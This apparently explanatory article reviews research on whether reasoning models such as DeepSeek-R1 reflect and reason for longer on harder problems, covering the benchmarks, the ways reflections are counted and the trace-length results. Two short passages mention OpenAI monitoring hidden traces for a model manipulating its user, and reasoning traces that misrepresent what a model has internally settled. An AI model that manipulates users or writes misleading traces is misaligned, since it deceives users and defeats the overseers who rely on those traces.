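# How self-checking and reasoning length in language models vary with problem difficulty

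## What is reflection in a language model, and why expect it to follow difficulty?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write extended working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. A reflection is any passage in the trace where the model checks, doubts, revises or abandons its earlier reasoning. Many people who study these models assume that the models reflect more on hard problems than on easy ones. Whether they do depends on what "hard" means and how one counts reflections.

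Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2 or of 3, but not of both. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one, might run:

> There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. I'll list them all and strike out the repeats: 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10... This is going to be long. I'll go back to the two totals. *(backtrack)* The multiples of 6 are in both groups, and there are 16 of them, so 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Wait, "not of both" means the multiples of 6 shouldn't count at all, so I have to subtract them twice: 50 + 33 − 32 = 51. *(rethink)* Let me check the 16. 6 × 16 = 96, and 6 × 17 = 102, which is past 100. So 16 is right. *(recheck)* The answer is 51.

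Backtracking abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. A rethink changes the approach or the reading of the problem, while a recheck tests a result already obtained without changing the approach. The rethink here is corrective because it turns a wrong result into a right one, and the recheck is confirmatory. These categories overlap in real traces, because a model that drops one line of reasoning often starts a new one immediately.

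Real traces also revisit earlier work far more. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) labelled 400 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using another language model to apply a scheme they had developed by hand. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, works through to a first answer, then goes back over its work, sometimes many times, before it settles. The traces came from four kinds of task, including mathematics and grammatically confusing sentences. Restating and settling took about the same length in all four, and the tasks differed most in how long the model spent going back over its work. For this model, then, differences in trace length come largely from how much it reflects.

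### From o1 to the "aha moment"

Earlier language models seemed unable to do any of this. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that a model had no way to correct its own errors while generating a solution, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. To address this, they used a second model to judge finished solutions.

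On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learnt to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the current one was failing. Outsiders could not measure this because OpenAI hid the raw reasoning trace and showed users only a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor traces that training had not made more presentable.

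That changed in January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and made its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and full traces public. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential". Its openness is why most published measurements of reflection concern open-weight models from 2025.

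The method appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek first trained a version named DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model produced 16 responses, and a program rewarded each one for a correct final answer and for setting out its working in the required format. Training then made responses more or less likely according to their advantage:

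advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training did not reward checking itself, but the responses grew longer and reflection became more common in them. In a well-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

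A later, longer version of the paper adds a word count. Three people listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* links a jump in response length to that change. Longer responses contain more of nearly every word, so the spike may not show that the model learnt to reflect at that point.

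Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had started, on 500 questions from the MATH set described below. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and calls to verify the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, though its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This suggests that reinforcement learning amplified a habit the model already had. They also found that the training formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. Some of the growth in length may therefore have nothing to do with better reasoning. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also learnt from example traces that people had filtered and corrected, so, as Marjanović and colleagues point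 out, some of its human-sounding patterns may come from that selection.

### The problem sets

Nearly every comparison of easy with hard problems uses some of the same few benchmarks. In mathematics, from easiest to hardest, they are:

- GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues: about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing, each with a number as its answer.
- MATH, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*: 12,500 school competition problems in seven subjects, 5,000 of them for testing. The model puts a number or expression in a box and a program compares it with the key. MATH500 (or MATH-500) is a sample of 500 that, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), covers all seven subjects and all five difficulty levels.
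- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions: papers of 25 multiple-choice questions for school pupils. Benchmark versions take a few dozen questions and often ask for the number itself.
- OlympiadBench, by He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*: 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese. About a fifth ask for proofs and the rest for open-ended answers, and 57% come with images. Two-thirds of the whole sits at the level of the Chinese college entrance examination, so it matters which part a study uses.
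- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 15 problems a paper and two papers a year, each answer a whole number from 0 to 999.

Two sets cover knowledge and science:

- MMLU-Redux: a subset of the older benchmark MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced the subset, re-annotated by hand, to measure how many of the original questions contain errors. The current release has 5,700 questions with four options each.
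- GPQA-Diamond: 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote them to defeat non-experts even with internet access.

The math benchmarks overlap, since MATH draws partly on AMC and AIME exams, but their order of difficulty still holds up reasonably well. Liu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solved 61.8% of MATH500, 43.4% of AMC, 28.4% of OlympiadBench and 16.7% of AIME 2024. The order was the same under all four prompting methods they tried.

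Mathematics and science benchmarks have no such order. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, so the science set was harder for it. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME and 77.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which makes the mathematics set slightly harder for that model.

These scores are old. By September 2024, GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguished the best models, and in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 92.9% on MMLU-Redux. The strongest models of late 2026 have saturated the other benchmarks too, including AIME and GPQA-Diamond, at least where a program can check the answer. When a study calls AIME "hard", the word describes its difficulty for the model tested, which is often small. The smallest model DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the same AIME problems.

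### Three senses of difficulty

People can assign each problem a difficulty level. MATH grades its problems from 1 to 5, following the website Art of Problem Solving. The grades are relative to each subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra is easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus. The website also has a finer scale from 1 to 10, which *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces. This scale places AIME problems 4 to 6 at level 3, the same level as the last five questions of an AMC 10 paper, which is considered an easier contest. It places AIME problems 13 to 15 at level 6, so the AIME alone spans at least four levels.

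Difficulty can also mean the number of steps that a solution needs. GSM8K problems take between two and eight. Multiplying two long numbers takes many more, but no step is harder than the one before it, so researchers can add digits to increase the number of steps without changing anything else. For less mechanical problems, the number of steps depends on which solution is counted. He et al. noticed that GPT-4V sometimes took a complicated route where a simpler one existed.

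The pass rate ignores human opinion altogether. It is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct:

pass rate = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₖ) ÷ k

Here k is the number of attempts, and each p is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per problem on AIME. A low pass rate means the problem is hard for this model under this prompt. The prompt can make a large difference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 rose from 33.0% to 61.8% when Liu and colleagues removed the template around the question.

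The three measures often agree, but not always. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally did slightly better on MATH problems of levels 3 and 4 than on those of level 1. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this partly to the small number of level 1 problems in the test sample. There were only 43, and the model missed one or two, mostly in geometry. The paper adds that the levels reflect what people find complex.

Pass rate is probably the measure of difficulty that best fits the idea that a model checks more when a problem is hard for it. But if wrong attempts tend to be long and contain more reflection, a problem with a low pass rate will show a lot of reflection simply because it has many wrong attempts. A researcher who averages over all attempts can't distinguish this from a model reflecting more because the question is hard.

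### Why reflection might follow difficulty

Harder problems should prompt more checking because they bring more errors and uncertainty, which give a model something to check. One reason to expect more errors is that they accumulate over the steps of a solution. If a model has an independent 2% chance of error at each step, it has a 96% chance of completing a two-step solution without error, an 85% chance for eight steps, and only a 55% chance for thirty. Skilled people make errors too. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, the medallist missed two because of small arithmetic errors.

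Training like DeepSeek's gives another reason to expect reflection to follow difficulty. If all 16 responses to a question are correct, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question about how to get the right answer. It can therefore learn how useful checking is only from problems it sometimes fails.

However, on a problem that the model always solves, a response with six needless rechecks earns the same reward as one with none, so rewarding correct answers doesn't discourage needless checking. A model trained this way could learn to check its work at regular intervals, whatever the difficulty. It would still reflect more often on hard problems, because they tend to have longer solutions. More reflection on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the model is responding to difficulty.

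Some individual traces support the expectation that reflection follows difficulty, and others don't. Marjanović and colleagues print one for a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. DeepSeek-R1 gets 3 almost at once, then goes back several times over what "half that much" could refer to, and gets 3 each time. Another trace concerns eight people around a table, three of whom want to sit together. The model treats the three as a block and reaches 720, which is correct, then tries other methods that give 240 and 480, and is still comparing the results twenty cycles later. It had a reason to check these results because they conflicted, but it had no such reason in the robe problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research and reports that a model's behaviour is closely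 tied to a problem's complexity, though its calibration is often imperfect.

Whether reflection follows difficulty matters for cost, because somebody pays for every token of it. On a collection of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. The extra tokens may well be worth paying for on competition problems, but they are not on the robe problem, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still overthinks simpler questions. If checking already follows difficulty, a cap on it would mostly hurt performance where checking is useful. If the model mostly checks regardless of difficulty, developers could remove much of the checking with little loss of accuracy.

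It also matters to anyone who reads traces to judge what a model is doing. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's hidden traces for signs that the model was manipulating its user. Reflection must rise with difficulty in a given model before a reader can soundly infer from a long run of "wait" and "let me check" that the model found the problem hard and that its answer is shaky. Even then, the trace can misrepresent what the model has already settled internally.

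## How is reflection counted, and why does the choice matter?

Comparing reflection on easy and hard problems requires a definition of what counts as a reflection. Researchers identify reflections in four main ways. They search the trace for words such as "wait" and "double-check", use a second language model to classify whether the whole response contains reflection, use a second model to label every step, or split the trace wherever a candidate answer appears, meaning a possible final answer that the model writes before it settles on one. These methods give different results even on the short counting trace in the previous section, which contains one backtrack, one rethink and one recheck.

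### Searching for words

A word search finds every place in a trace where an expression from a given list appears. It takes almost no compute, even on millions of tokens, and anyone with the list can repeat it.

The lists differ a great deal. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses two English words, "Wait" and "But". *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses 13 expressions, including "but", "however", "oh" and "hmm", so the sentence "x is even, but y is odd" counts as reflection. Liu and colleagues used a much stricter list of 15 expressions. It includes "recheck", "reconsider" and "go over the steps", but not "wait" or "try again", which they found often gave false positives.

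Leaving out "wait" greatly lowers the count for some models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's outputs with a list that includes "wait", and that word accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections detected. Liu's list would probably miss most of those. Liu and colleagues chose their list for base models, which have not yet had any reinforcement learning and whose responses often wander off topic. They also found that the common phrases differ between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while DeepSeek's models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again".

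Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models and found that its use comes mostly from training data. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, wrote "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 89.5% of the problems. The newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote it 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 96.4%. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B rarely wrote "wait" and opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. A difference in word counts between two models may therefore be a difference in vocabulary, so it is safer to compare easy and hard problems within a single model.

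Even within one model, "wait" doesn't always follow an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, a model with public training stages, the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted. They then looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the word appeared in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. Some of the cases without an error may be genuine rechecks of correct steps, so 25.4% isn't a rate of false detections, but the word alone doesn't show which cases those are. About a fifth of the occurrences of "wait" belonged to chains such as "Wait, wait", which a simple counter scores as two reflections.

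A word search also misses checks that contain none of the listed words, such as when a model calculates 6 × 17 a second time without labeling it as a check.

### Judging the whole response

A second language model can, in principle, recognise a silent check. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each question with its full response and asked for a brief explanation and one of four categories:

- 0: the response is off-topic, incoherent or overly repetitive.
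- 1: it tries to answer the question but does not reflect.
- 2: it reflects to any degree, with or without one of the listed expressions.
- 3: it consists only of Python code for the calculation, with no reflection.

The result is one label per response. A single double-check and forty of them both earn a 2, whether or not they help.

Both the word list and the judge made mistakes. In one response, the word list counted "increase k and check again" as reflection, although the phrase was just a step in the solution method, which tried values of k until one worked. Another response looked for the largest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. It tried 496, which is not a multiple of 3, then 492, which is. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled this ordinary search as reflection. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two detectors so that each would filter out the other's errors.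 The combined method misses checks that use none of the listed words, which only the judge can recognise.

They applied this double test to DeepSeek-V3-Base and five other base models, and nearly all of them already reflected. This result can make reflection look more common than it is, because they counted a question if at least one of its eight responses reflected. If each response had an independent 10% chance of containing a reflection, about 57% of questions would count.

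Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They sampled 100 responses to each question that had earlier drawn at least one reflective response. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, reused the double test on small models. They trained Qwen2.5 models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and measured the "reflection ratio", the share of 4,000 responses to MATH500 that contained reflection. It rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 training examples. Accuracy often fell at the same time. Even the 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 50% to 45% on average across AIME, AMC and MATH500. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models quickly picked up the surface style of reflection before learning to reason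 better.

In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection contributes to length. But a longer response has more chances to contain a listed phrase and be counted as reflective, so some of the association would appear even if reflection added no length.

### Labelling each step

Researchers count reflections in a response by splitting the trace into steps and labeling each one. *ReflCtrl* (2025) does this with little compute by splitting at blank lines and searching each piece for phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". Other researchers use a language model to label the steps.

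Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, split traces at line breaks and gave GPT-5 one step at a time. A step counted as reflection only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check" or "this approach might be wrong". GPT-5 then saw each reflective step again with the surrounding text and labelled it as a rethink or a recheck. This separates kinds of reflection that a word list combines, but the strict rule again excludes steps that check work without saying so. In one trace in the paper, the model announces that it will check its calculations, then goes back through a series of sums and writes "Correct" after most of them. The announcement meets the rule, but the sums may not, because the prompt excludes steps that mainly calculate, even though the checking happens in those steps.

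Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) used different labels in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 classify each step, shown together with the one before it, as Propose (try a new idea), Deduce (continue the current line of reasoning), Verify or Backtrack. In traces from an updated DeepSeek-R1, 33.3% of steps were Propose and 62.0% were Deduce, leaving 4.7% for Verify and Backtrack together. Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace or more.

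The two studies used different models and problems, but their definitions alone could produce much of this gap. Long and colleagues count a step that proposes another approach as reflection, whereas Li and colleagues label it Propose. If every Propose step counted as reflection, the share in the DeepSeek-R1 traces would be 38% instead of 4.7%. The 38% would be an overestimate, because the first idea in a solution is also a proposal but doesn't revise anything.

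### Splitting at candidate answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, identified reflections by where possible final answers appeared in the trace, not by whether a passage sounded reflective. They gave a language model the problem and the trace with numbered lines, and asked it to list every line that stated a possible final answer. The model also completed trivial last steps. For example, if the problem asked for the last three digits of a number and a line gave the whole number, the model recorded the last three digits. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong, and the text between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection.

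This method captures silent checks if they come after one candidate and end in another. It also shows directly whether a reflection changed the answer. But it misses everything before the first candidate, so a model could check ten intermediate results and abandon two approaches on the way to its first answer without any of this being counted. The method can also count reflections where there was no checking, because its instructions are to record a candidate again each time the model restates it.

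Multiple-choice questions cause a further difficulty. *The First Impression Problem* uses a simpler search, looking for the earliest passage that contains the model's eventual answer. The paper notes that a model may reason towards an option without writing its letter. On such questions, the method falls back on words that signal a summary or a reflection, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a word list.

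Applying the methods to the counting trace by hand gives these results:

| Method | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word list of Liu and colleagues | 0 reflections | All three |
| Word list of *From Emergence to Control* | 1 ("Wait") | The backtrack and the recheck |
| Word list of *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* | 2 ("Wait", "check") | The backtrack |
| Judge for the whole response | "Reflects" | How often |
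| Step labels of Long and colleagues | Probably 3 | Nothing here, as each reflection is announced |
| Candidate answers (67, 51, 51) | 2 | The backtrack, which comes before 67 |

### From detections to a number

Once a method has marked the reflections, there are several ways to turn them into a measurement:

reflection count = number of reflections in one trace

reflection density = reflection count ÷ length of the trace, in steps or tokens

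reflection prevalence = responses with at least one reflection ÷ all responses

share after the first candidate = tokens after the first candidate answer ÷ all tokens in the trace

Suppose trace A, from an easy problem, has 20 steps and 8 reflections, and trace B, from a hard problem, has 100 steps and 25 reflections.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection count | 8 | 25 |
| Reflection density | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% |
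| Contains a reflection? | Yes | Yes |

The model's reflection count was about three times as high on the hard problem as on the easy one, but its reflection density was lower. Prevalence was 100% for both problems. Three studies could each report one of these results from the same two traces and seem to contradict each other, although all three would be right.

The share of reasoning that comes after the first candidate can give yet another result. If all steps are equally long, and A takes 8 steps to reach its first candidate and 12 more afterward, its share is 60%. If B takes 80 steps and then 20 more, its share is only 20%, even though it does more work than A after its first candidate. In the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, this share ranged from 16.8% to 47.8%.

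The right measure depends on the question. The number and length of reflections matter to someone paying by the token. But the count is a poor guide to whether difficulty makes a model more inclined to check, because longer solutions contain more reflections even when the model checks at a constant rate. Density corrects for length, but it can fall on a hard problem even when the model checks more, because the rest of the solution has grown faster than the checking.

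Density also depends on how the researcher splits the trace into steps. If someone split A into 40 shorter steps and each reflection still produced one flagged step, its density would fall from 40% to 20% with no change in the text. Li and colleagues split traces at blank lines, line breaks, question marks and full stops. They got 25,978 steps from 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 11,316 from gpt-oss-120b's traces for the same 100 problems. Densities from studies with different splitting rules are not comparable, and tokens are a somewhat safer unit than steps.

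Average reflection density also depends on how traces are combined. The mean of the two densities above is 32.5%, but pooling the traces gives 33 reflections in 120 steps, or 27.5%. Pooling gives more weight to long traces, which tend to come from hard problems.

Prevalence has the most serious limitation. Suppose that each step has an independent 5% chance of being a reflection, whatever the difficulty. Then:

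prevalence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. For 20-step traces this is 64%, and for 100-step traces it is 99.4%. The model is no more inclined to reflect on the longer problems, yet prevalence rises by 35 percentage points. Beyond that length the opposite problem appears: the chance per step could double and prevalence would hardly move, because almost every response already contains a reflection.

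Many reasoning models are in that position. At 3.25 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, a 3,000-token trace contains about ten on average, so nearly every such trace will contain at least one. Prevalence is more useful where reflection is still uncommon, as in the small models of Luo and colleagues before training. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) measures prevalence in 500 responses from an instruction-following model, counting any response that contains a phrase such as "hold on" or "verify". Even there, prevalence could differ between two sets of responses just because their lengths differ.

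### Do the detectors agree with people?

Most of the published agreement figures are high, but they often test something narrower than whether a method finds the reflections.

Long and colleagues had a person relabel 1,000 steps, and GPT-5 agreed on 88.7%. Of the 113 disagreements, 89 were steps that GPT-5 had left unclassified, so the labels it did assign nearly always matched the person's. But GPT-5 had already flagged all 1,000 steps as reflections, so the test supports the division into rethinks and rechecks but doesn't measure how many reflections GPT-5 missed. Similarly, in the check by Kang and colleagues, people judged about 94% of 426 extracted candidate answers to be correct but did not search the traces for candidates the model had missed.

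Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's labels agreed with expert labels on 92.5% of 200 randomly chosen steps, which means 15 errors. Verify and Backtrack steps are so rare in their data that a sample of this size would contain only about six to nine of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore have mislabelled every Verify and Backtrack step in the sample and still reached 92.5%.

Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

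κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), every pair among GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a word list agreed on more than 85% of steps. This result is hard to interpret because high agreement can arise by chance. If two detectors each flagged a random 10% of steps, they would agree on 82% of all steps, mostly because both left the same ones unflagged, and κ would be about 0. Agreement between detectors also doesn't show that they agree with people.

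When researchers do report κ against human labels, agreement is often fairly high. Long and colleagues report 0.81. *BiasTrace* (2026), which studies traces about social bias rather than mathematics, reports 0.64 to 0.84 for a group of labels that includes "Meta Reflection". Its other labels reached only 0.30 to 0.46, and the researchers dropped two that fell below 0.3.

A model judge with a respectable κ can still get a trend backwards, as Kou and colleagues found when they compared OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. A panel of people labelled 60 sentences without knowing which version had written them. By their labels, weighted to represent the full set of sentences, the share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One model judge, with a κ of 0.64, found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second, with a κ of 0.71, found a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. Sixty sentences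 is a small sample, but detectors also disagreed on the wider set of traces. The rate of DeepSeek's ten reflective words rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens, while the first judge's count of revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences. The crude word count was probably the better guide to the direction of change.

The first judge gave a wrong result because its errors were concentrated in one of the two groups. It counted far too many revisions in the traces from before reinforcement learning. A judge's errors could also be concentrated in either easy or hard problems. For example, a judge that counts routine arithmetic as checking would inflate the reflection count wherever such arithmetic is common. Long, Kang and Li and their colleagues report a single agreement figure for all problems, which can't rule this out. Separate figures for easy and hard traces would be much more informative.

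## Do models reason for longer on harder problems?

Most studies find that models reason for longer on harder problems, at least when the model has some chance of solving them. On problems far beyond a model's ability, traces sometimes get shorter again. These changes in length matter when counting reflections, because a longer trace has room for more of them. Length is easier to measure than reflection because nobody has to decide what counts as a check. Researchers can measure it even when a developer hides the traces, as long as the developer reports how many tokens the model used.

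### Hard questions and failed attempts

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 attempts per question from four open-weight models of 2025. They took 30 questions each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025, and added the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each model, they then sorted the questions into three equal groups by that model's own pass rate. These are the average trace lengths on the mathematics questions, in thousands of tokens:

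| Model | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Medium, right | Medium, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 | none | 14.8 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 | none | 15.3 | 20.9 | 23.0 | 31.7 |

These models write more on questions that are harder for them, even when they answer correctly. Across all attempts, traces in the hard group were 2.2 to 3 times as long as those in the easy group. Wrong attempts tend to be long, but they don't fully explain this difference, because correct attempts at hard questions were still 1.8 to 2.9 times as long as correct attempts at easy ones.

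Reasoning length may rise more steeply with difficulty than these results show. Hassid and colleagues excluded attempts that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, which probably removed more attempts at hard questions than at easy ones. This might also explain why the first two models' wrong attempts were not longer on hard questions than on medium ones.

Among attempts at the same question, however, shorter ones were more often right. When Hassid and colleagues took only Llama-Nemotron's shortest attempt at each mathematics question, 63.4% were right, compared with 47.7% for a randomly chosen attempt and 28.9% for the longest. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest of the four models, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%. But on AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scored lower with its shortest attempts (66.7%) than with random ones (72.3%), though the difference amounts to fewer than two of the 30 questions.

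A model can need longer traces for harder questions and still do better with shorter traces on any given question. As an invented example, suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90% of its attempts, averaging 4,000 tokens when right and 8,000 when wrong. It answers a hard question correctly in 20% of its attempts, averaging 12,000 tokens when right and 18,000 when wrong. Its overall average is then 4,400 tokens on the easy question and 16,800 on the hard one, although on each question its shorter attempts are more likely to be right.

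The likely reason is that a correct answer requires a certain amount of work, and a harder question requires more. Attempts at the same question share that requirement, so they differ mainly in the extra work caused by problems such as a wrong turn, an abandoned approach or two conflicting results. When one attempt is longer than others at the same question, the extra length is therefore often a sign of trouble. It doesn't necessarily cause the wrong answer, and stopping the model earlier might not have helped.

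Hassid and colleagues provide weak evidence that reasoning length affects accuracy. They took 1,000 questions with ten reasoning traces each and trained three copies of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on one trace per question. The first copy was trained on the shortest traces, the second on the longest and the third on random ones. The copy trained on the shortest traces averaged 57.9% on the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for random ones.

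The shortest attempt can also be too short. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and a distilled DeepSeek model trained to imitate R1, and ranked each question's responses by length. On MATH, DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response, but the distilled model did best with its second shortest. On GSM8K, DeepScaleR did best with its second shortest response and the distilled model with its fourth shortest. In all four cases, accuracy fell as responses got longer than these.

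### Backtracking in right and wrong attempts

If wrong attempts are long because the model is in trouble, they should contain more backtracking. Hassid and colleagues counted ten words and phrases as signs of it, including "wait", "alternatively", "going back" and "hmm". These are the average counts per attempt:

| Model | Mathematics, right | Mathematics, wrong | GPQA-Diamond, right | GPQA-Diamond, wrong |
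|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 89 | 107 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 92 | 173 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 152 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 | 122 | 237 |

The counts are higher in wrong attempts for every model, but they overstate backtracking because the list includes "but" and "however". Wrong attempts are also longer and come more often from hard questions, so the gap combines the effects of failure, length and difficulty.

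When Hassid and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts of similar length, the right ones still contained fewer of the listed words in nearly all cases. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest model, on mathematics. There the words appeared, if anything, slightly more often in right attempts, once every 92 tokens on average against once every 102 in wrong attempts. Its wrong attempts at mathematics therefore contained more apparent backtracking mainly because they were longer. In the other three models, wrong attempts also contained more apparent backtracking per token. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, the words appeared once every 63 tokens in wrong attempts and once every 117 in right ones.

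Hassid and colleagues split these counts by correctness and length but not by pass rate, so the counts don't compare easy questions with hard ones. The counts also cover whole traces, without separating work on a first candidate answer from checks made after it.

On GPQA-Diamond, trace length again rose with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 8,100 tokens on the easy third, 11,400 on the medium third and 17,900 on the hard third. But in the hard third, correct attempts were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models. This may be because the questions are multiple-choice. When a model usually fails a question, many of its correct answers may be lucky guesses that follow the same reasoning as its wrong ones.

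### How steep is the rise?

The rise looks weaker in competitive programming. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected 790 problems from contests held between July and December 2024 and submitted the models' code to the original contest websites for judging. It grouped the problems into three levels, mostly following the sites' own ratings. On Codeforces, for example, problems rated 800 to 1500 counted as easy, those up to 2400 as medium and those up to 3500 as hard. Only two of the nine models were reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-o1.

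Yang and colleagues measured length in characters and found that reasoning models wrote about 60% more on medium problems than on easy ones, and about 15% more on hard problems than on medium ones. This made hard traces about 1.8 times as long as easy ones. For most models, the increases were only about 30% and then 15%. The reasoning models averaged around 10,000 characters, far more than the others wrote, even on simple problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models reason too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

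The second half of that conclusion is hard to test with these models. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 40.66% of easy problems, 2.62% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, and Skywork-o1 solved nothing above the easy level. The 15% step is therefore between problems the models nearly always failed and problems they always failed. It is little evidence of how length changes with difficulty among problems a model can solve, and since neither model solved a hard problem, there is no way to tell how much reasoning would have been enough.

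Reasoning length also clearly rises with difficulty on questions about images. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *MME-Reasoning*, a set of 1,188 questions with pictures, such as Sudoku grids, mazes and chess positions with a mate in one move. They chose questions that need little specialist knowledge and labelled each one easy, medium or hard. As difficulty increased, average output grew by up to 5,000 tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini and up to 3,000 for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL. It grew by less than 300 for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which don't have a long reasoning stage.

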